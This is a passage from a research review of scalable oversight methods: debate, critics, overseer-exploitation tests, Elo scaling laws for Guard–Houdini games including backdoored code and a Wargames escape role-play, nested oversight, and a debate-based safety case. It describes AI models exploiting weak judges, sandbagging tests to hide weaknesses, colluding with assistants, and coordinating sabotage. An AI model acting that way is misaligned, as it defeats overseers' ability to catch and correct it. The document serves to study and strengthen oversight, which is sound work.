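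Two other ideas also failed. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, since a right solution might expose a wrong one, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than with one solution at a time. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps, which ought to be easier to check, led to a lower peak and a steeper fall. These experiments were smaller and preliminary, but they show that making the judge's task easier doesn't necessarily make the judge harder to exploit.

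It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic have to learn together. They also cite an experiment that found little benefit from improving the critic, but it imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping those that did best with the judge. This takes much less compute than real training, but it can only find behaviour that the original model already shows sometimes, so it may underestimate what a trained solver can get past a fixed critic.

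Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar 2026 experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which one model proposed solutions, another criticised them, and a much smaller model judged. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose to between that of a model trained with no critic and that of one trained on the answer key. But in the version with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic always received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it also spoke last. The researchers regard both as flaws in the rules of the debate. They present the experiment as an illustration, since the main results came from one random seed and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on the baseline's.

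Training has also exposed problems with another debate design, prover-estimator debate, which partly addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train models on long reading tasks with known answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### How much does the truth pay?

The proposer's solutions kept improving while the judge got worse. This is possible because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, which the judge's accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the judge approves 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones. Most of its verdicts on right solutions are mistaken, but a right solution still earns two and a half times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still pushes the model towards right solutions.

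Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the difference directly. The tester runs the method twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If an honest AI can bring the judge to 80% and a dishonest one can bring the judge to 60%, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A positive figure means that telling the truth pays better.

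A judge that always agrees with the AI can score well on accuracy, but its ASD is zero because it believes honest and dishonest AIs equally.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use the ASD to predict how often an AI that responds to its incentives will tell the truth:

share of true answers = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where a smaller β means that the AI responds more strongly to reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the share is 57% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 0.1. If lying paid better by the same amount, the figures would be 43% and 5%. Optimisation pressure therefore makes a good method better and a bad one worse, and a small advantage for lying can do a lot of damage once training is strong enough.

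Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial comparing several methods on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the AI agents had a calculator that the judge lacked. For the reported scores, they replaced the logarithms with a similar measure that can't become infinite. Debate rewarded telling the truth more than the other methods did. A single argument with no opponent, a simplified version of training on human feedback, was no better than rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the AI, was worse than that. In debates, the advantage of telling the truth grew as the agents became more persuasive. One weak judge and 100 easy questions are a slim basis for ranking the methods, and Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment demonstrative.

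A more basic problem is that the dishonest arguments come from models told to lie, not from models that training has made good at lying. Before training, the overseer in the first table would look excellent on a measure like this, because it approves 90% of right answers and only 2% of wrong ones. The few wrong answers that persuade it would hardly affect the average. After training, nearly all the remaining wrong answers would be persuasive ones, and lying would score better than honesty on the same measure. The agent score difference is a better measure than accuracy, but testers need to test it again after training.

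### Rewarding a model for exploiting the overseer

Ordinary training may fail to find an overseer's weakness by luck, and a slightly longer run or a different model might find it. One response is to reward the model for finding it. This design needs two overseers: the one on trial, and a better-informed reference overseer that can tell how good the answer really is. The model's reward is

R = R₀ + α(R₀ − R₁),

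where R₀ is the score from the overseer on trial, R₁ is the score from the reference overseer, and α sets how much the model gains from the difference between them. When α is zero, this is ordinary training.

Suppose both overseers give a good answer a score of 3, while a bad answer gets 2.8 from the overseer on trial and 1 from the reference overseer. In ordinary training, the good answer wins by 3 to 2.8. Adding α times the gap between the two overseers' scores, with α at 0.375, raises the bad answer to 2.8 + 0.375 × 1.8 ≈ 3.5 and leaves the good answer at 3, so the model learns to give the bad one. This exposes a weakness that ordinary training narrowly missed. If the model still gives good answers under this pressure, that is much stronger evidence for the method than good answers from ordinary training.

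Researchers tried the design on a simplified version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick the good words on the table and avoid the bad ones. A language model learned to give the clues, and a fixed program guessed the words. The true score was the number of good words guessed before a bad one. The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws, such as ignoring some of the bad words.

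When the overseer simply scored each clue and ignored one of the four bad words, setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words. The overseer's own score fell by only about 0.05, so anyone watching that score would have noticed almost nothing. Exploitation was much harder to produce in consultancy, where the model also had to name the words it was aiming at. Lowering the true score by about 0.3 then required a worse flaw and an α of 0.75.

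This gives testers a way to compare methods, by measuring how much reward a model needs before it starts to exploit the overseer. A model's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that a method is safe. In the Codenames experiment, a simple program that picked the best of many random clues exploited the overseer more than the language model did under similar pressure. A more capable model might do so too, which is one reason to repeat the test with every new model.

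The experiment also showed which of an overseer's flaws a method can make up for. Consultancy helped an overseer that was too lazy to look through the good words. Adding a critic to point out bad words that might be guessed first helped an overseer that neglected the bad words. Neither helped an overseer that was biased when comparing two words, because the method still relied on that comparison.

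Several judges with different biases might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tried panels of judges in their debate experiments, and weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%. No kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, whatever its size. The debaters were fixed models, so the results don't show whether a panel is harder to exploit in training.

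Rewarding a model for exploiting its overseer may also fail to reveal how it will behave elsewhere. Baum argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary work could learn to obey safety rules only during that training.

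## Does oversight keep working as the capability gap widens?

A company can retest its oversight method on each new model, but it would also like to know in advance how much more capable than its overseers a model can become before the method fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They modeled oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and an adversary trying to get past it ("Houdini").

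### Ratings for overseers

The approach borrows the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. If d is the overseer's rating minus the adversary's, the overseer's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer who is 100 points ahead wins 64% of games, one who is 400 ahead wins 91%, and one who is 400 behind wins 9%.

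Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play each other as both overseer and adversary, then chose the ratings that best predicted who won. Each model got a separate rating for each role, since a model may be good at finding hidden faults but bad at hiding them.

They then compared these ratings with general capability. For that they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. They expected a curve with three parts:

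- Below some general score g₁, a model can't really play the game, so its rating stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and a higher score g₂, the rating is the minimum plus α × (g − g₁), where g is the model's general score. If the slope α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 Arena points gains 50 points in the game.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and the rating is flat again.

They tested this shape on a version of Nim, a family of simple games with known winning strategies. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by making the total 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, because they can follow any move by the opponent with one that makes the two moves add up to five. The models wrote programs that played against each other. Ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for stronger ones, and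 levelled off once the programs had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models strayed from the curve. In real oversight nobody knows the best strategy, so nobody can predict where the upper plateau begins.

### Four games

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates someone each night. By day the remaining players talk and vote someone out. The five villagers are the overseers and win by voting out the Mafia player. As models' general capability rose, they got better at both roles but improved faster as villagers.

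The debate game followed Kenton and colleagues' 2024 format, with three rounds of argument and the judge as the overseer. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. Engels and colleagues had expected this, because a strong debater on the wrong side faces a strong debater on the right side. The pattern held on three of four question sets, each with only 20 questions, and capability made little difference in either role on the fourth. A commenter on the team's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether this means that debate is limited by the judge's resistance to deception. In these results it is, since the debaters' capability hardly mattered.

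In Backdoor Code, the adversary alters a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input. The overseer then inspects the code. Adversaries' ratings rose faster than overseers'. More capable adversaries were better at making a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. If the adversary failed to make a working backdoor, the overseer won without having to find anything. The faster rise is therefore less worrying than it looks beside the other three results. The rules also favour suspicious overseers, since one that flagged every program would win every game.

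The last game, Wargames, is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape, and another plays its monitor. Each submits five actions a month for five months, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general capability performed better as monitors, but their performance as adversaries stayed about the same. The narrator's tendencies may have influenced the results. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, who seems to come from a character on a chat site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

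The slopes matter because overseers and adversaries will both improve. Suppose overseers gain one game point for each Arena point and adversaries gain half a point. If both sides gain 200 Arena points, the capability gap stays the same, but the overseer's position in the game improves by 100 points. If the slopes were reversed, it would worsen by 100 points. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for oversight methods in which overseers start with an advantage and benefit more from extra capability than adversaries do.

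### Overseeing in small steps

When an overseer is much less capable than an AI, overseeing it through a series of intermediate models might work better than overseeing it directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Burns and colleagues tried a similar chain of labellers in chess. Each step is easier than direct oversight across the whole gap, but every step has to succeed.

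Suppose that one Arena point is worth one game point in both roles. Let g be the total capability gap, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which a model's rating as an overseer exceeds its rating as an adversary. Then the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

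| Built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 38% |

An overseer could cover a 400-point gap in one jump or in two steps of 200 points. With no advantage, it wins each step 24% of the time and both steps only 6% of the time, which is worse than attempting the whole gap at once. With a 300-point advantage, it wins the single jump 36% of the time, because it is still 100 points behind. In each of the two smaller steps it is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so it wins both about 41% of the time. A third step would make each game easier, but not by enough to offset the extra chance of failure.

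Splitting the gap therefore helps only when the overseer's task is a fair amount easier than the AI's. For a 400-point gap, the overseer's advantage has to exceed about 174 points before two steps beat one. If the gap is below about 240 points, splitting it never helps, however large the advantage. When the gap and the advantage are both large, splitting can help a great deal. With a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 800, one step succeeds 24% of the time and six steps succeed 86%.

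Suppose the final AI is always 100 points ahead of the first overseer in the game. Under the formula, the best chance of success rises from 41% to 61% as the AI's lead in general capability grows from 400 points to 600. Engels and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The improvement comes from a larger built-in advantage rather than the wider gap. That advantage must grow from 300 points to 500 to keep the lead in the game at 100, which makes the early steps much easier.

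None of the four games has slopes of exactly one, so Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to each game to look for the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseers' ratings, as capability rises | Adversaries' ratings | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise faster | Rise | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rise | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rise steeply | 10.0% |
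| Wargames | Rise | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The far better figure for debate can't be compared directly with the rest, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The online summary says that success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, but this can't be true of debate because of the 50% baseline.

These success rates are very low for anything meant to keep a dangerous system under control. Engels and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the United States sets a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Under the Elo formula, an overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points to fail only once in 10,000 games.

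The risk also recurs with each generation of AI. If every round of oversight has a chance p of failing for good, and rounds happen at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still having control drops to one half is

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

If a round takes place every six months and each has a 10% chance of failure, the half-life is a little over three years. Cutting the chance of failure to 1% extends the half-life to about 34 years. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could one day provide a usable value of p.

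### Is one capability score enough?

The calculations use a single number for a model's capability. One reason to do this is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one score predicts benchmark results well. However, the second paper also cites an analysis that needed another factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

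The single factor may now explain less than it used to. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after models trained for long reasoning arrived. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is very weak evidence. Krakauer also notes that comparing old models with new ones inflates the correlations, because the new ones are better at everything.

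A score that predicts benchmark results may not predict skill at oversight. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) tested models on a smaller version of Mafia. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap, lightweight model, was the best at identifying the Mafia player and was right 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model on most measures, was right 50.6% of the time, no better than voting at random. A trend line fitted to many models' ratings can hide exceptions this large, which matters because a company chooses a particular model as its overseer.

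Game ratings can also measure the wrong skill. In a tournament described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), most failed games of Secret Mafia ended in under three turns because of errors, while a full game takes eight to twelve. The rankings therefore mainly measured which models could avoid breaking the rules.

A similar problem appears in debate. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each debater and judge could solve the problems alone. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%, while gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge 59.0%. The gaps are almost the same, at 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points, yet debate clearly helped only Qwen's judge.

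Carro and colleagues chose their judges partly by benchmark scores and consider the capability gap widest for people and small open models. A general measure of the gap would group these judges together, but debate helped people and hurt the small Gemma model.

The best method may also change as the gap widens. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, but two stronger tiers did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If the pattern holds, a company that tests methods with capable judges could choose the wrong one for judges who are far less capable than the AI. The collaborative format is also risky because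 a weak judge has little basis for rejecting a false answer that both consultants agree on.

### Past the strongest model tested

Engels and colleagues tested models that scored from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were more than 274 points apart. They extrapolated the success rates at a 400-point gap from fitted lines, assuming that no plateau begins above that range. The strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and current models are far more capable.

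A small error in a fitted slope causes a larger prediction error the further the line is extended. Suppose a fitted line puts the overseer 100 points behind at a 400-point gap, for a success rate of 36%. If the adversary's true slope is 0.25 higher than the fitted one, the overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. If it is 0.25 lower, the two are level and the overseer wins 50% of the time.

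Some of the lines also look unlikely to continue. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improved by writing more backdoors that worked. Once nearly all of them work, further gains would have to come from concealment, which didn't improve over the range tested. Taken literally, the flat lines mean that the most capable AI imaginable would be no harder to oversee in Wargames than Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. It seems more likely that capable models had no way to use what they knew in the game. However, Engels and colleagues changed the rules to see whether stronger adversaries would gain an advantage, and this had little effect.

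Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the effect of capability without adversaries. Fifteen models each solved about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged a sample of all the models' answers. Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models may miss some of the same errors, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

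This differs from Backdoor Code, where backdoors written by stronger models were no harder to detect. Those backdoors were deliberate and fairly simple, and Engels and colleagues say people would often find them obvious. Zhou and colleagues studied mistakes that the models hadn't noticed themselves. Their results are probably the better guide for work such as a safety analysis, which could be wrong without anyone intending it.

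The results from Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to distrust straight-line trends. Averaged over all the problems, a model's accuracy as a judge rose almost in a straight line with its ability to solve the problems itself. But when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, this trend held only for those of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, more capable judges were hardly better at all. A tester who looked only at the average would have expected steady progress on the hard problems, where there was almost none. These were mostly open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the plateau may be different for newer ones. Rating current models in the four games of Engels and colleagues would also show whether the 2025 trends still hold.

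### From winning a game to trusting a model

In all four games, the overseer knows its role and has a definite thing to look for, such as a backdoor or a Mafia player. A reviewer of a safety analysis may instead need to notice a mistaken assumption that the reviewer shares, with no adversary involved. The adversaries in the games were models told to deceive, and none had trained against these overseers. Engels and colleagues say such training would be more realistic but wasn't possible with the many proprietary models they used.

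The formula for nested oversight also assumes that once an overseer wins a step, the model it has overseen becomes a trustworthy overseer with all the skill its rating implies. But catching a backdoor doesn't make the model that wrote it trustworthy. Someone still has to correct that model and confirm that the correction worked, and none of the games includes this.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could increase or reduce errors. If two steps each succeed 64% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 41% if they are independent, but it could range from 28% if they never fail together to 64% if they always fail together. The bigger worry is that the 64% figure for the second step may be wrong. Suppose the first overseer removes most of a model's bad habits but leaves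 it slightly too willing to excuse a certain kind of shortcut. The first step counts as a success, yet the model is a worse overseer than you would expect from its rating. Small faults of this kind could build up along the chain without any single step counting as a failure.

Testers could check this by running a whole chain with existing models. They could plant the same known fault in several models of increasing capability, have a weak trusted model find and correct it in the first, then have the corrected model do the same for the second, and so on. They would know at every step whether the fault was still there, and could compare the final result with the one they got by multiplying.

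## What could justify trust beyond the tested range?

Running a whole chain of models with planted faults would extend the tested range, but the real task would still lie outside it. To rely on a test result for the real task, a company has to assume that the stand-in task resembles it in the ways that affect how well the method works. The company can't check this assumption by comparing the method's performance on the two tasks, because it doesn't yet know how well the method does on the real one.

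Scientists who experiment on animals face the same problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers test a chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. The results are a good guide only if the chemical acts similarly in people, but if researchers already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

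Sometimes people can check an extrapolation by acting on it and seeing what happens. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) describes how the US communications regulator used laboratory experiments to choose an auction design for broadcasting licences. The real auction in 1994 went as expected. A company that relies on a safety analysis may also find out later whether the analysis was right, but by then the model is in use.

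In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott points out that assuming a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then aware of the fewest differences between the tested cases and the new ones. A company that followed this rule would trust its oversight method more in an unfamiliar field than in one it had studied closely.

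### Comparing mechanisms

Steel's solution is to compare how things work in the two cases, stage by stage. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but studies had not found that they do so in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and people process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model for people, without having to test whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

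This worked because they only had to compare the stages where the species were most likely to differ, rather than observe the whole process in people.

A tester could treat debate in the same way. A critic can prevent a mistake in a safety analysis only if it notices the flaw and explains it, and the judge checks the explanation and acts on it. The tester can observe some of these stages on the real analysis, for example by reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The tester can also remove an essential experiment from the analysis and see whether the critic notices. If it doesn't, the company learns that good results on programming problems didn't carry over, even without knowing whether the original analysis was right.

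Passing these checks would be weaker evidence. The real task is most likely to differ at the stage where the critic must notice an assumption it shares with the author of the analysis. Nobody can directly test whether the critic would notice it without already knowing that the assumption is wrong.

Russo also points out that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so a match at the observable stages may be misleading. Steel's argument supports only the limited conclusion that a cause has some effect in the new population. Applied to debate, it could show that debate helps some judges with some safety analyses, but a company also needs to know how often the judge will still be wrong.

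Using a method can change the thing it was tested on. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, both landowners and poor labourers gained. But two crops meant landowners had to harvest quickly, so they began renting machines, and the labourers' wages suffered. An accurate study of the village before the project would have been a poor guide to the village afterwards. Training an AI against an overseer can have a similar effect, because it changes the answers the overseer has to judge.

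### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an oversight method makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they had treated more than 30 patients. The true rate may be far below the limit, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

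The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions each reworded ten times, and the method always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%. If the answer key would reveal only half of the method's failures, 300 independent trials with no detected failures give a limit of 2%.

The largest problem for oversight is that the limit on the failure rate applies only to tasks from the same source as the test questions. Suppose 95% of a company's real questions resemble the test questions and 5% are of a new kind. If testing puts a limit of 1% on the failure rate for the familiar questions, the method could still fail on all the new ones, for an overall failure rate of almost 6%. Testing a million more familiar questions couldn't bring the overall limit below 5%. Even if the test questions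 are identical to the real ones, an AI that can tell when it is being tested may answer differently in real use.

### A safety case built on theory

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, provided its assumptions hold there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an argument of this kind would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

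The company trains the agent by debate before using it and continues this training during use. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. The errors that remain are too few to cause serious harm.

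Nobody knows the correct answers, so the company can't support the second claim by marking the agent's work. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has judges rule on every branch. This process is too large to run, but they assume it would usually reach the truth. The company would then need a proof that a real debate, which follows only one branch, almost always reaches the same verdict.

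Tests can check some of the assumptions behind these claims better than others.

| Assumption | Could a test check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Partly, by training its opponent further and seeing whether the agent starts to lose |
| Nobody can win with a flaw that neither debater can find | Tests can look for such arguments, but the safety case calls for a proof |
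| Judges make few systematic mistakes | Directly only where someone knows the answers |
| Small errors in an argument's parts don't change its conclusion | Yes for a particular argument, but not for every future question |
| Continued training keeps up with changes in the agent's work | Partly, by checking how often training happens and what it covers |
| Serious sabotage takes many bad actions | Partly, by having experts look for ways to do it with few |

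On the first assumption, Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training, which they call a major gap. If a model avoids a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, researchers may think training has finished when it hasn't.

They expect the third assumption, about human judgement, to be among the hardest to support. They think random errors should cancel out during training, but systematic errors would not. They suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not apply to fields where nobody can check the answers. The argument therefore still faces the extrapolator's circle, which it was meant to avoid. Their example is also limited to research questions on which they expect people to be less biased. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, argued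 that human judgement is systematically flawed on many safety research tasks.

Even a few wrong verdicts may matter. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and who see the judge's verdicts but never the right answers. In ordinary learning from labels, a good learner's error rate can settle close to the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that this can fail in debate. In some problems where the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to

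d × k.

Each wrong verdict can therefore cause several mistakes, and the damage grows with d. These problems were constructed to prove the point, and the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most harm. The result therefore leaves open whether random errors would cancel out, but it means that a judge who is usually right may not be good enough.

### How delicate can an argument be?

The fourth assumption in the table is stability, which the methods for avoiding obfuscated arguments also need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates it with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If a debater says 66 papers do so but the claim is false, at most 49 can meet that standard, so the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error, and will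 probably find one within a few tries. If the debater says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper is enough to overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

Under the rules proposed there, the opponent can also win by showing that an argument is this delicate. The honest strategy then works on each question, whatever the other debater does. The older prover-estimator method guaranteed only that an honest estimator would win on average.

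Stability is easier to check than human judgement because a tester doesn't need to know whether an argument's conclusion is true. The tester can change the argument's estimates slightly and see whether the conclusion changes. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence on stability blank. If few important research questions have stable arguments, debate could still be safe but would often be useless.

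A stable argument can still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake about every part of it. Suppose all 66 papers use a faulty method and the judge doesn't recognise the fault. The opponent then loses whichever paper it picks. The theory treats human judgement as a black box that debaters can only query, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no set of rules can do substantially better under that assumption. To do so, researchers will need to make assumptions about how people judge, and test those too.

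The proofs can contain errors. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the problem. A computer-checked proof would guard against such mistakes, but it couldn't show that real judges are as reliable as the theorem assumes.

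### From a low error rate to a safe system

Even if debate keeps the error rate low, the last of the four claims depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.5% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires at least 20 bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, a run contains five bad actions on average, and the chance of 20 or more is about one in three million. But an agent that takes no bad actions in 199 runs and only bad actions in the next has the same average error rate, and it can commit sabotage in one run out of 200.

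Buhl and colleagues try to make such coordination harder by resetting the data centre and debating the final paper several times before anyone uses it, but they note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They judge the argument "not strong with current techniques". For now, it is mainly useful for separating the assumptions a company could test from those it would have to accept without testing.

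### Testing every new model

A company could avoid extrapolating from weaker models by testing its oversight on the model it is about to use, in the setting where the model will be used. But the testers need some way to know when the overseer has missed something.

Suppose a company fears that its model could hide a security hole in the software that runs its data centre. Testers could train a copy of the model to get past the reviewers, break into a forbidden server and delete a harmless file. They could tell whether the copy had succeeded by checking for the file, even if the reviewers had noticed nothing. If the copy succeeded, the real model could probably break in too and do something worse. If the copy failed despite serious training, the company would have good evidence that its reviewers could handle this model on this job. It would repeat the test for the next model and each new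 kind of work.

Most of this test is the real task, so it requires much less extrapolation than a score on exam questions. But the harmless act has to be about as hard to hide as the harmful one. Breaking into the server is the difficult part in both cases, so the comparison is reasonable here. The testers also have to imagine the right kind of failure, which may become harder as models become more capable than the testers.

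The model also has to try its best. It could deliberately fail the test to keep a weakness in the review process hidden for later use, so the company would need separate evidence that its training can bring out what the model is able to do. If overseers use AI assistants, the assistants might cooperate with the model under test. Researchers have so far found counterexamples to every formal test they have tried to define for this case, though they consider the counterexamples unrealistic.

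Retesting works better for flagrant misbehaviour than for poor judgement. For a safety analysis, testers could plant a dangerous flaw in one model and train another to argue convincingly that the flawed model is safe. This would show whether reviewers can catch an author who knows the conclusion is false, but testers would learn less about whether reviewers can catch an honest mistake that they share.

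### Moving in small steps

Retesting each model also fits the longer-term plan of overseeing AI in small steps, in which each trusted model helps people assess the next. But the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about could enter at any step.

Besides the errors that optimisation pressure favours, AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Agents' later solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

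Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Ten experiments then give reassuring results, each twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the experiments are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 in 5 to about

1 / (1 + 4 × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10% chance this theory is wrong after the results are in. If it is wrong, the experiments provide no information, even if every one was carried out and reported correctly. The overall risk is therefore about 10% of 20%, or 2%, which is roughly 80 times higher.

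Bowkis and colleagues warn that such connections can be hard to find. Several studies may be connected as a group even if no two of them are connected. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the experiments that relied on it being unable to do so become unreliable at once. Reviewers could simplify the problem by concentrating on a few important studies, but they would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose those studies, possibly an AI agent.

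Safety engineers already use diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and these might help. Testers could also directly measure whether AI agents combine evidence correctly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to predict events whose outcomes are connected. In another proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Both tests have known answers, so applying their results to the real assessment would still require some extrapolation, but they test the part of the work that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

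The argument explains how small steps can fail but doesn't establish how often they will. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. A small step should also be less likely to bring surprises than a large one. A company that goes slowly has more time to discover a mistake, though this helps only if there is some way to detect it.

### An older disagreement

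Researchers were already arguing in 2021 about whether lessons from weaker models would carry over to stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that year on a draft of Cotra's proposal for sandwiching experiments.

Cotra hoped that work on existing models would build practical skill and might reveal a lasting solution or a way to verify one. Cotra thought it was probably impossible to meet a standard that treats every method as unsafe until someone has an argument in advance that it is safe. Cotra thought a less strict standard, which depended on how AI systems turned out, might be good enough.

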